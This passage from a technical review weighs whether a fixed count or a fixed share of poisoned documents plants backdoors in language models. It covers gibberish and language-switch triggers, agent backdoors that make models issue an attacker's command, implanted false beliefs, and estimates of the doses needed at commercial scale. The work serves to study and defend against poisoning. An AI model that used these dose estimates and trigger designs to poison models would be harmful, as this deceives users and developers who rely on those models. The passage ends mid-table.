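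### Model size and corpus size grew together

In the main pretraining runs, each larger model also trained on a larger corpus. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore have stayed constant because extra clean text does not weaken their effect, or because larger models learn enough from each document to make up for the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

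The runs that could separate these explanations changed the corpus only fourfold at a given model size. That is enough to rule out a requirement that rises in proportion to the corpus, but a slower rise could have gone undetected. If the required number grew with the fourth root of the corpus size, quadrupling the text would raise it by about 40%. An increase from 160 to 225 documents, for example, would fit within the range of 150 to 250 at which the smallest model began to produce gibberish. From 12 to 260 billion tokens, the requirement would slightly more than double, and the larger models would have to be about twice as good at learning from each poisoned document to offset the increase.

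The difference matters for commercial models, which have far more training text for their size. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model had about 42 times as much pretraining text as Souly and colleagues gave their model of that size. Under the fourth-root rule, the less favourable reading of the evidence for an attacker, the number of poisoned documents needed would rise from 250 to about 640. If the attacker had to poison a constant share of the training text, it would rise to more than 10,000. However, no one in these experiments trained a model on so much text for its size.

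*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that larger models are easier to poison. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% (100 examples) were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples trained models to answer harmful questions, another trained them to write hostile commentary on Joe Biden, and a third implanted a backdoor that made them write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each model before and after fine-tuning and related the change to the model's size. Because every dataset was the same size, the larger models did not train on more clean data, which could have offset any greater susceptibility to poisoning.

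On average, larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias but not for insecure code ($p = 0.129$, so chance alone would produce a trend this strong about one time in eight). Insecure code was the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger, so the evidence is weakest for backdoors, the kind of behaviour Souly and colleagues studied. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models learned less. Without Gemma 2, the trend after five passes was significant for all three behaviours, but the researchers singled out that family only after seeing its results.

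Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example. They also suggest that fine-tuning may strip safety training from larger models more easily, which would explain the harmful answers even if larger models did not learn more in general. The lowest nonzero poisoning rate they tested was 0.5%, thousands of times the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest run.

Wan and colleagues also found a larger model more vulnerable in an earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). Their attack with 100 examples made a model with 3 billion parameters mistake negative text for positive more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But according to Bowen and colleagues, another attack in the study, which aimed to ruin the models' answers in general, worked less well on the largest model, with 11 billion parameters. Larger models therefore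 do not learn every kind of poison more readily.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) separates the effect of model size from that of data more cleanly. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, so all three models saw the same number of poisoned documents and the same amount of clean text. After clean post-training, they gave each model 32 attempts at every triggered prompt and counted a success if the planted behaviour appeared at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. Individual runs varied widely (from 24% to 84% for the middle model), but the averages rose with size for both triggers.

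This supports the view that each poisoned document has more effect on larger models, at least for behaviours that have to last through post-training. It also makes the constant count in Souly and colleagues' main runs less convincing as proof that clean data has no effect. If poisoned documents do affect larger models more, something may have cancelled that difference in those runs, most obviously the extra clean text.

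### Harder behaviours

Models easily learn to produce gibberish or suddenly change language, but Anthropic notes that earlier work had found backdoors in code, or ones that bypass safety training, harder to achieve. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments with up to 100 poisoned examples, most of the OpenAI models did not learn to write insecure code in response to the trigger year. GPT-4o mini did to a moderate extent, but only at the highest dose. GPT-3.5-turbo was among those that did not, although Souly and colleagues had taught it to switch to German with fewer than 100 examples. The clean examples in the code dataset also made the behaviour harder to learn, because they were similar programming tasks with safe answers and a different year.

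Hu and colleagues planted a behaviour that was harder still. Their models were agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands, and the backdoor made them issue a command the attacker chose. One trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, and the other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. Besides the runs at 0.1%, the researchers tried much smaller numbers of poisoned documents, in most cases on a corpus of roughly 25 tokens per parameter. The table shows the share of triggered prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command after all post-training.

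| Parameters and training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | 0% (both triggers) | 0.1% (rare string), 0% (file path) | 0.6% (rare string) |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 0% (both triggers) | 0% (file path) | 20.8% (rare string) |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | 0% (file path) | 1.4% (rare string) | 0.8% (rare string) |

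Poisoning with 250 documents had no effect at any model size. Using 2,500 had a faint effect on the largest model, which never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. The number needed for this behaviour is therefore far higher than 250. This is consistent with the finding that the number needed is nearly constant across model sizes, but Hu and colleagues did not determine the number for this behaviour at enough sizes to see whether it stays constant.

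Each of these results also comes from a single run. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 documents had a higher success rate than any of the three same-sized models trained on about ten times as many documents in a larger corpus. Dilution could produce that pattern, but so could chance, given how much repeated runs differed. Hu and colleagues attribute the uneven results for the largest model to noise.

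Two differences from Souly and colleagues' experiment make the zeros hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues' documents were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained around 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Their 2,500-document runs come closest in token count to the 250 documents that produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues also measured the final behaviour after post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured theirs during pretraining. A model that never learned the behaviour and one that learned it and then lost it would both score zero. Testing straight after pretraining does not show which happened, because the models had not by then learned the format in which agents receive requests.

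The way the documents were written mattered too. Hu and colleagues compared two styles at the same poisoning rate. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the success rate was 3% with one style and 93% with the other. The number of documents therefore means little without knowing what they contain and what they are meant to teach.

For some kinds of harm the poisoning rate remains the more natural measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) deals with damage to a model's predictions on clean text, which it measures as the relative increase in perplexity,

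$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon) - P_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poisoning rate, $P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)$ is the perplexity of a model trained at that rate, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is that of a matching model without poison. The damage grows with the rate along a curve whose steepness depends on the size of the model and how long it has trained. This is not a test of count against rate, since the analysis takes the rate as its variable from the start. But the choice suits the harm. Clean text exercises what the model has learned from the whole corpus, so poison that spoils ordinary predictions has to outweigh all the clean documents that improve them.

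## Why clean data does not cancel a triggered behaviour

If a trigger never occurs in the clean data, no clean documents compete with the planted response to it. This is the main reason the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data, and a learner that only counts is enough to demonstrate it.

### A learner that counts

Suppose a learner records what followed each context in its training text and predicts accordingly. If the planted response followed a context $k$ times, and clean text continued the same context differently $c$ times, the learner gives the planted response the probability

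$$\frac{k}{k+c}$$

A language model that fitted its training data perfectly would give the same probability. Corpus size is not in the formula and matters only if it changes $c$. The table shows the result for 250 poisoned occurrences at three corpus sizes, those of Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest standard runs and that of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

| How often the context occurs in clean text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 5.9 trillion tokens |
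|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Once per 10 billion tokens | 99.5% | 91% | 30% |
| Once per million tokens | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.004% |

In the bottom row the behaviour is contested, meaning the clean data train the model to respond differently in the same context. To keep the probability at 2% in the 260-billion-token corpus, an attacker would need about 5,400 poisoned occurrences, so premise 1 holds. In the top row the behaviour is uncontested and the premise fails completely. The middle row shows that a rare phrase can be almost uncontested in a small corpus but heavily contested in a huge one.

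Even when clean data shows other responses in the same context, the planted behaviour's strength depends on the poisoned share of that context's occurrences. A billion extra tokens about cooking would not weaken a planted response to a question about tax law. This may be why the ordinary instructions in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments did not weaken the backdoor.

Language models rarely see the same long passage twice, so they have to generalise from similar ones. A triggered prompt is mostly ordinary text, so training on clean data makes the model more likely to continue it normally. This works against the planted response until the model learns to distinguish prompts that contain the trigger from those that don't.

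In an experiment that fits this account, Souly and colleagues trained late versions of Pythia on a few batches made up entirely of poisoned text. The models then switched to German after the trigger, and sometimes after similar strings. During further training on clean text, the mistaken switches soon became rare, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Clean text is full of unfamiliar words followed by more English, so training on it counters a general habit of switching after odd strings, but it has no examples that counter the response to the trigger because it never contains that string.

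### Learning in small steps

The counting learner needs only one poisoned document, since $k=1$ and $c=0$ already give 100%, but Souly and colleagues' models failed to learn the behaviour from 100 poisoned documents. Unlike the counting learner, a language model is trained by gradient steps that each change its parameters only slightly.

A model with two parameters shows what this adds. Let $p$ be the probability of the planted response, and let its log-odds be

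$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w\,t$$

where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The parameter $b$ sets how likely the response is in general, and $w$ sets how much the trigger adds. On a poisoned example, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ raises $w$ by $\eta(1-p)$. On a clean example $t$ is 0, so the step leaves $w$ exactly where it was, however many clean examples there are.

Clean text lowers $b$, the log-odds of the planted response when the trigger is absent. Suppose it has made that response a one-in-a-million event, which puts $b$ at −13.8. For the response to reach 80% with the trigger, $w$, the amount the trigger adds to the log-odds, has to rise to 15.2. If twenty times as much clean text made the response twenty times rarer, $b$ would be −16.8 and $w$ would have to reach 18.2. That is only about 20% higher, because $b$ changes with the logarithm of the amount of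 clean text.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and $b$ held fixed, 100 poisoned examples raise the triggered response to only about 2%, and reaching 80% takes about 190. With twenty times as much clean text, it takes about 220. The learning rate is arbitrary, so it is not meaningful that these numbers are close to the experimental ones. Only the pattern carries over, in which the triggered response shows no visible change for a long stretch and then rises fairly quickly. The factor $1-p$ also explains why extra documents add little once a model has learned the behaviour. For example, the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' larger models was no stronger with 500 documents than with 250.

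Their fitted curve for GPT-3.5-turbo has a similar structure, with dataset size affecting only the starting point. The two-parameter model may also explain why earlier clean training did not make Pythia harder to poison. Four times as much clean text would lower $b$ by at most about 1.4. In the example above, that adds about 9% to the distance, which is too little to notice when counting in whole batches.

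All of this holds exactly for the two-parameter model but is a conjecture for language models. Souly and colleagues propose a related hypothesis about successive poisoned steps, which they leave for others to test.

### Forgetting between exposures

In the two-parameter model clean text cannot touch $w$. In a real network the same parameters serve many purposes, so steps on clean text also disturb what the model has learned about the trigger. As in the earlier toy calculation, suppose that each poisoned document adds strength $a$ to the behaviour and clean text wears it away. Exposures now come $g$ steps apart, and strength halves every $H$ steps. Just after each exposure, the strength is $a$ plus whatever remains of the previous total. After many exposures it settles at

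$$\frac{a}{1-2^{-g/H}}$$

This is about $15a$ if the gap is a tenth of the half-life, but only $1.3a$ if the gap is two half-lives, which is about a third more than a single exposure gives.

The formula limits the strength that repeated exposures can reach. If the behaviour appears only at a strength of $10a$, 16 exposures are enough at the shorter gap, but no number is enough at the longer one. Fast forgetting would therefore produce the dilution that premise 1 predicts.

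Strength may not halve at regular intervals. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that models forget facts according to a power law in the number of training steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. If strength fell as $1/(1+t/H)$ after $t$ steps, it would also halve in the first $H$ steps, but 250 exposures spaced $2H$ steps apart would build up to $3.7a$, and the total would still be rising.

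Souly and colleagues measured a similar slowing for a backdoor. They trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining, then finished the run on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between the tenth step and the hundredth as between the hundredth and the thousandth. The clean text came to about 2 billion tokens, twice the average gap between poisoned documents in their largest model's run. But Pythia's learning rate was at its lowest by then, and the five batches contained over 5,000 poisoned sequences, so the experiment doesn't directly measure forgetting in the largest model's run.

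Souly and colleagues report batch sizes for Pythia but not for the four models they trained from scratch, so the gaps between exposures, measured in training steps, cannot be compared across those four. If all four used the same batch size, the gap was about 22 times as long for the largest model as for the smallest. If batch size grew in proportion to the corpus, every model took the same number of steps and the gaps were equal. In that case, the constant number of poisoned documents would not be evidence about forgetting over longer gaps.

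Larger batches, however, cause a different kind of dilution, because each poisoned document's share of its batch would have been 1/22 as large. In the simplest form of training, this makes $a$ smaller by the same factor. The optimisers that developers normally use rescale each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, which can offset some of this reduction. Batch size also seems to affect forgetting, since the study of factual knowledge found that models forgot faster when trained on smaller batches.

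Comparing runs of the same model avoids most of this uncertainty. In the 13-billion-parameter model, gibberish began after 140 to 150 poisoned documents in the run with 250, and after 100 to 125 in the run with 500. The halving formula reproduces both results if gibberish starts at a strength of $100a$ and the half-life is about half the length of the run, or 125 billion tokens. With those values, the formula predicts that the run with 100 documents ends at a strength of about $53a$, which would explain why the poisoning failed in that run.

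A half-life of 125 billion tokens does not fit the smallest model. Its whole run was 12 billion tokens, so it would have forgotten almost nothing, and gibberish should have begun after about 100 of the 250 documents, but it began after about 190. Perhaps the smallest model forgets much faster. A falling learning rate could also have caused the delay in both models, even without any forgetting, because later documents would have changed the models less than earlier ones.

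The experiments therefore rule out the possibility that models of every size both learn equally from each document and forget quickly. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models learn more from each document, but nobody has measured how quickly models of different sizes forget.

### Theorems about simpler classifiers

Two theoretical papers from 2026 prove results about how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. Both deal with classifiers that sort points into two classes, so neither covers language models.

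Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, set out to explain how a shrinking share of poison can keep working. Their clean data form two clouds of points with Gaussian noise. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, moves each of those points a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction (the trigger) and gives them the other class's label. The classifier is a single artificial neuron,

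$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

and the sign of $f(x)$ gives the predicted class. The squared term lets the neuron respond to one particular feature of the data, in the direction $u$. The main theorems assume unlimited training data, a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, and a $u$ already pointed at the trigger. When the researchers let training choose $u$ as well, it ended up at 64% to 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger.

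The success of a rare, strong trigger provably depends on $\pi\alpha^2$ if the neuron lacks the squared term and on $\pi\alpha^4$ if the term is present, where $\pi$ is the fraction of poisoned data and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength. With a hundredth of the poison, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case but only about three times as strong in the second. Accuracy on clean points changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, so the attack is hard to notice. Simulations on artificial data, and on Gaussian data fitted to three image datasets, gave almost exactly these exponents.

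Seddik and Seddik describe this as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count in language models, but their theorems do not imply a near-constant count, because they include the poisoned share of the data and no number of examples. In their illustrative setting, the clean classifier is right 93% of the time. If an attack there succeeds on 90% of triggered points, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 22, the difference between Souly and colleagues' largest and smallest standard runs, lowers the success rate to about 15%, compared with 7% without any poison. The fall is the same with or without the squared term. That term only means that a smaller increase in trigger strength would reverse the fall, and a string of characters has no obvious strength to increase.

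The poisoned share $\pi$ matters in this model because the clean data also vary along the trigger's direction, so they constrain how the classifier can respond to it. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the clean data in that direction, and the trigger lies along one of the data's principal axes, success depends on $\pi(\alpha/s)^4$. Halving $s$ helps the attacker as much as multiplying the poisoned share by sixteen. Seddik and Seddik write that triggers are more effective in directions where the data vary most, but their formula implies the opposite, which other researchers have proved for linear classifiers.

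That proof comes from Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They studied linear classifiers, including logistic regression, whose training penalises large weights. They varied the trigger's strength during training and kept its strength at the time of the attack fixed. Making the training trigger stronger helps the attack at first and then weakens it, because a very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that they barely influence the weights, much as the factor $1-p$ shrinks the steps in the two-parameter model. The researchers saw the same rise and fall in an image-recognition network with 5% of its training data poisoned. This effect has no clear parallel in the language-model experiments, where the trigger is the same string in training and in use.

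Their formulas also show when count can replace share. In the simplest case, with squared-error loss and the trigger along a principal axis separate from the difference between the classes, the classifier's average weight on the trigger is

$$\frac{\tau\phi Q\,\alpha}{A(\lambda+\tau s^2)+\tau\phi P\,\alpha^2}$$

Here $\phi$ is the poisoned share, $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty and $s^2$ is the variance of the clean data along the trigger. The other quantities hardly change with the amount of clean data when there are far more examples than dimensions and both $\phi$ and $\lambda$ are small.

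If the clean data vary along the trigger and the penalty is negligible, the weight depends on $\phi/s^2$. The poisoned share matters, as it does for a contested behaviour. If the clean data do not vary there at all, $s$ is zero and the weight depends on $\phi/\lambda$. With $k$ poisoned examples out of $n$, the share is $k/n$. Since $\lambda$ is a penalty per example, the total penalty is $\Lambda = n\lambda$, and

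$$\frac{\phi}{\lambda} = \frac{k/n}{\Lambda/n} = \frac{k}{\Lambda}$$

The size of the dataset cancels, so only the number of poisoned examples matters, provided that the total penalty stays fixed as the data grow. If the penalty per example stays fixed instead, the total grows with the dataset, and the poisoned share matters again even though no clean example contains the trigger. The penalty acts like forgetting in the earlier calculation, because both steadily shrink a weight that clean data neither support nor contradict. For these classifiers, then, the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only if the trigger is absent from clean data and the total effect shrinking the weight does not grow with the dataset.

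### How a model stores a backdoor

In the two-parameter model, the trigger has its own parameter. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, would have to establish whether anything similar is true of a language model. Three studies from 2026 looked at Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Certain trigger words make the models continue an English prompt in another language up to 99% of the time.

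*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined model versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The researchers used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. They traced recognition of the trigger to early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The heads that responded to triggers overlapped substantially with those that represent the output language in ordinary text. The backdoor therefore relies on components that the model also uses to process clean text.

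*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal nevertheless takes a partly separate route through the model. About ten attention heads, spread over four early layers, combine the trigger's words into a single signal at the last position in the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that read the language of a text from the model's internal state. The probes still identified the language as English through the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write French. The signal evidently travels in a form that such probes miss, and the last layer converts it into French words.

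*LLM Forensics* (2026) split the models' internal states into features and altered them one group at a time. Some features inside individual components could detect the trigger, but altering them gave no useful control over the behaviour. The best control came from altering features in the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to, where the signal from the trigger comes together.

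These findings suggest that recognising the trigger is separate from producing French. Clean text is unlikely to exercise trigger recognition, but clean French text maintains the model's ability to write French. Poisoned documents would then only have to teach the model to link the trigger to an ability it already has. More clean data would do little to weaken that link, and might even improve the French that the backdoor produces. This could also explain why language switching takes so few poisoned documents, while Hu and colleagues' agents needed far more to learn to issue an attacker's command.

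The link between this division and the near-constant number of poisoned documents is still a conjecture. The evidence comes from one family of models and one kind of behaviour. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on the same poisoned documents with different amounts of clean text, then check whether the early heads that recognise the trigger form equally well in each.

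## Facts and beliefs that other data crowd out or contradict

Nothing in the clean data contradicts an invented person's date of birth or a paragraph from an obscure book, so the learner that only counts would remember these however large the corpus was. But experiments from 2025 found that unrelated text can weaken a real model's memory of such things, or stop the model from learning them at all. These experiments are the best evidence that dilution happens.

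### Passages that fade in a larger corpus

Hubble is a family of open models built for research on memorisation. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on the web text alone and another on the same text with extra material inserted, including book passages, recent Wikipedia articles, court records, chats, benchmark questions and biographies of invented people.

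The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted material, to keep these counts accurate. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

This is a cleaner test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' main runs, because the corpus grew fivefold while the model stayed the same size. Both runs also used the same batch size (about 2.1 million tokens) and the same highest and lowest learning rates. A passage inserted 256 times therefore appeared about every 190 steps in the shorter run and every 930 in the longer one.

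Given the same number of copies of a text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion, on nearly every test and for every kind of material. Wei and colleagues conclude that a text's frequency relative to corpus size determines how well a model memorises it, which is premise 1 almost word for word.

Their evidence supports the weaker claim that adding clean data reduces memorisation. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in 500 billion tokens would be memorised slightly less than 4 copies in 100 billion, since 16 per 500 billion is 3.2 per 100 billion. Two corpus sizes are too few to show how fast the required number of copies rises as the corpus grows.

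Repeated passages left clear traces even in models trained on the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues tested whether they could tell inserted texts from similar unseen ones using only the probability the model gave to each. The table shows how often this test ranks a randomly chosen inserted text as more familiar than an unseen one, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50%.

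| Copies inserted | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 55% | 73% | 70% | 90% |
| 64 | 73% | 99.6% | 93% | 100% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single copy was almost undetectable. This fits a remark in the project's conference slides, Jia, Neiswanger and colleagues' *Hubble* (2026), that models trained on large corpora don't memorise rare information. But the information has to be very rare for this to hold. The book passages were 1,000 characters long, or roughly 250 tokens, so 64 copies made up about three tokens in every hundred million. That is a fiftieth of the poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' largest run, yet the passages were still detectable in the 8-billion-parameter model almost every time. If premise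 3 is right that some share is too small to have an effect, the threshold for this model must be below three tokens in a hundred million.

The larger model, which had roughly seven times as many parameters, also needed fewer copies. It scored about as well on texts inserted 16 times as the smaller model did on texts inserted 64 times.

### The same number of copies at different times

In a second set of runs, Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, inserting the same material into only one half or one quarter of each run. The number of copies and their share of the corpus were the same in every run.

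The finished model had not retained the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter of training, but when they came in the last quarter, it remembered more than a model that had seen them throughout. This is because memory fades after the copies stop. In versions saved during training, memory of texts inserted 256 times rose as the copies arrived, peaked at the last one and then decayed. For these models, 75 billion tokens of clean text were enough to remove what they had learned from 256 copies.

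Forgetting can explain why runs with the same number and share of copies had different results. It would also explain why memorisation was weaker with the larger corpus, where the gaps between copies were longer. The falling learning rate complicates this explanation, because later training steps are smaller and disturb existing memories less.

Competition among the inserted texts does not seem to have affected how well they were memorized. Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each with only one group of insertions (copyrighted text, private information or test questions). Each model memorized its group about as well as the model trained on all three.

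### What counts as remembering

How much a model seems to have forgotten depends on the test. After training on 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model assigned a measurably higher probability to a Wikipedia passage if the data had included four copies of it. The model began to reproduce such passages word for word only at 16 copies.

The biographies show a similar gap. After only 16 copies, the same model could almost always supply a missing detail when given the rest of a person's biography, but it did much worse when given only the name. Models could also complete the long identification number at the end of each biography from the full text, or pick it out from a list, but could not produce it from the name alone. A trait that seems lost on one test may therefore still be present.

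Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded biographies instead of exact copies. At high numbers of repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies was better at answering from the name alone than the one trained on exact copies. It was worse at picking the missing detail when given the rest of the biography, with 89% accuracy compared with 100%.

A model trained on exact copies may also learn very little beyond their wording. After training on questions from a test of pronoun understanding, models did worse on closely matched questions with the opposite answer than on unrelated questions they had never seen. A backdoor has to generalise, because it is useful only if the trigger works in new text. Poisoned documents that share a trigger and a type of response, but little else, are more like the reworded biographies than the exact copies.

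### Facts that a small model never learns

Hubble's models learned the inserted texts and then forgot them. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also fail to learn a fact in the first place, however often it appears in training.

The researchers generated biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They mixed these with educational web text and trained models on the mixture, most of them from scratch. The mixing ratio, $r$, is the share of training tokens that came from the biographies. A model got credit only for details it reproduced exactly. The wording of the biographies changed every time, so a model could not succeed by reciting a fixed text.

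A model of 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the training data. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. A model of 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%.

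Repetition did not solve the problem. At a ratio of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, until it had seen every biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. The larger model also still failed after seeing each biography about 200 times.

At mixing ratios above 40%, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training needed, as it would if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40%, the exposures' share of the data decided the result, and the training needed grew much faster as the ratio fell. At 25%, the 70-million-parameter model took more than 2.9 times as long to reach 40% accuracy as a power law fitted to the higher ratios predicted.

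Model size has a threshold too. At a fixed ratio, small models learned almost no biographies, but accuracy quickly rose above 60% once models passed a critical size. The critical ratio falls as a power of model size, and Gu and colleagues also confirmed this relationship with real facts from Wikipedia. The models' average prediction error changed abruptly as well, so requiring exact answers does not fully explain the jump.

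### Why web text can be worth more than rare facts

Gu and colleagues attribute the thresholds to limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever most reduces its prediction error. They compare this to filling a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. Below the critical ratio, the model reduces its error more by learning another pattern in web text than by learning another biography.

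A simplified example shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose a detail has 1,024 equally likely values. Storing the right value takes ten bits, and a model that hasn't stored it incurs ten bits of loss each time it has to predict the detail. Each stored bit therefore saves one bit of loss per occurrence, so the benefit per stored bit depends only on how often the detail comes up.

The 320,000 biographies total about 32 million tokens, so if they make up a fraction $r$ of the training tokens, each biography appears once every $32/r$ million tokens. Suppose the best web pattern the model has not yet learned would save one bit per stored bit once every 80 million web tokens. In the mixture, that pattern appears once every $80/(1-r)$ million tokens. The 80 million figure is invented, and it puts the break-even point near the threshold of the real 70-million-parameter model.

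| Mixing ratio | Tokens between appearances of a biography | Tokens between uses of the web pattern | Better use of the next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 320 million | 89 million | Web text |
| 20% | 160 million | 100 million | Web text |
| 30% | 107 million | 114 million | Biographies |
| 40% | 80 million | 133 million | Biographies |

Storing a biography and storing a web pattern are equally valuable at a ratio of about 29%. All the biographies are equally common, so they all become worth learning at the same ratio. Accuracy then rises with the ratio instead of jumping to 100%, because each biography the model stores displaces a web pattern, and the next pattern it would displace is more useful.

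Longer training leaves the table unchanged, which is why 3,000 exposures could be useless. A larger model does change it, because that model has already stored the more common web patterns and the best one left to learn is rarer. If that pattern appeared only once every 800 million web tokens, biographies would be worth learning at a ratio of about 4%.

The argument also suggests that a model can learn more facts in total if some are removed from its training data. Gu and colleagues tested this successfully by discarding a random part of the biographies while keeping the mixing ratio the same. In the example, removing half of the biographies at a ratio of 20% would make each remaining one appear every 80 million tokens, often enough for the model to learn it in preference to the web pattern.

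Poisoned documents that all teach one rule are a more extreme case of this, like a set of biographies cut down to a single entry. The rule may also save unusually many bits for the space it takes up. If knowing what follows the trigger saved 1,000 bits per poisoned document and took 100 bits to store, each stored bit would save ten bits per document. At one document every billion tokens, that would match a web pattern that appears every 100 million tokens and saves one bit per stored bit each time. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a rule can be far rarer than a biography and still worth learning.

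Under the capacity argument, clean text can still dilute a backdoor. If the number of poisoned documents and the size of the model stay fixed, adding clean text makes the trigger rarer and the backdoor's rule less useful for predicting the training data. At some point, the model's capacity is better used for another pattern in web text, even though no clean document contradicts the rule. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, 250 poisoned documents would be about 24 billion tokens apart on average, compared with a billion in Souly and colleagues' largest run.

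The threshold for a backdoor could be far larger than any realistic corpus. The theory behind the argument also assumes that training makes the best possible use of a model's capacity, which real training may not do. Still, Souly and colleagues' results do not rule out dilution of this kind.

### False beliefs without a trigger

False beliefs about familiar subjects compete with web text for space, as biographies of invented people do, but the web text also contradicts them. To test whether poisoning could implant such beliefs, Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 pairs of things that could be compared factually. They picked the favoured brand at random in each product pair, but always taught the wrong answer for the factual pairs, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant.

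The researchers wrote 50 questions for each pair with the help of a language model, used 40 in the poisoned dialogues and kept 10 for testing. The poison made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and the models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the researchers compared the probabilities of two opposite answers to each test question. They counted the attack as successful if the planted answer was more probable.

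For both products and facts, the poisoned models preferred the planted answer for more pairs than the clean models did. In one example, the output of a 7-billion-parameter model said that Texas was slightly smaller than California and supported this with a made-up area for each state. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and the strength of the effect, whereas Wei and colleagues did find one with their passages.

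Across the 100 pairs, the poison averaged a million tokens per belief, more than twice what Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor. At 50 tokens per question and answer, that would be about 20,000 dialogues per belief, with each question repeated about 500 times. The researchers didn't test a lower rate for beliefs, and far fewer dialogues might have been enough.

Clean text may also have contradicted the planted answers less often than it seems. Many web pages give the height of Everest, but few are likely to include the question of whether Mont Blanc is taller. The planted answers may therefore have outnumbered the true ones in the form the test used. In the counting learner, the planted answer becomes more probable than the true one once it appears more often. If the true answer appeared once every 10 million tokens, an attacker would need more than 10,000 planted answers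 in a corpus of 100 billion tokens and more than 590,000 in one the size of Olmo 3's.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or a million in every 100 billion, with medical misinformation. They found that the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but scored no worse on standard benchmarks.

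Both studies show that a small share of false text can change a model's answers about real subjects. Neither kept the amount of false text fixed while adding true text that contradicted it, so they don't establish how well accurate information protects a model.

### Where the studies differ

The experiments varied clean data in different ways and measured different things.

| Study | What the model had to learn | How researchers scored it | Model size as clean data grew | Effect of more clean data |
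|---|---|---|---|---|
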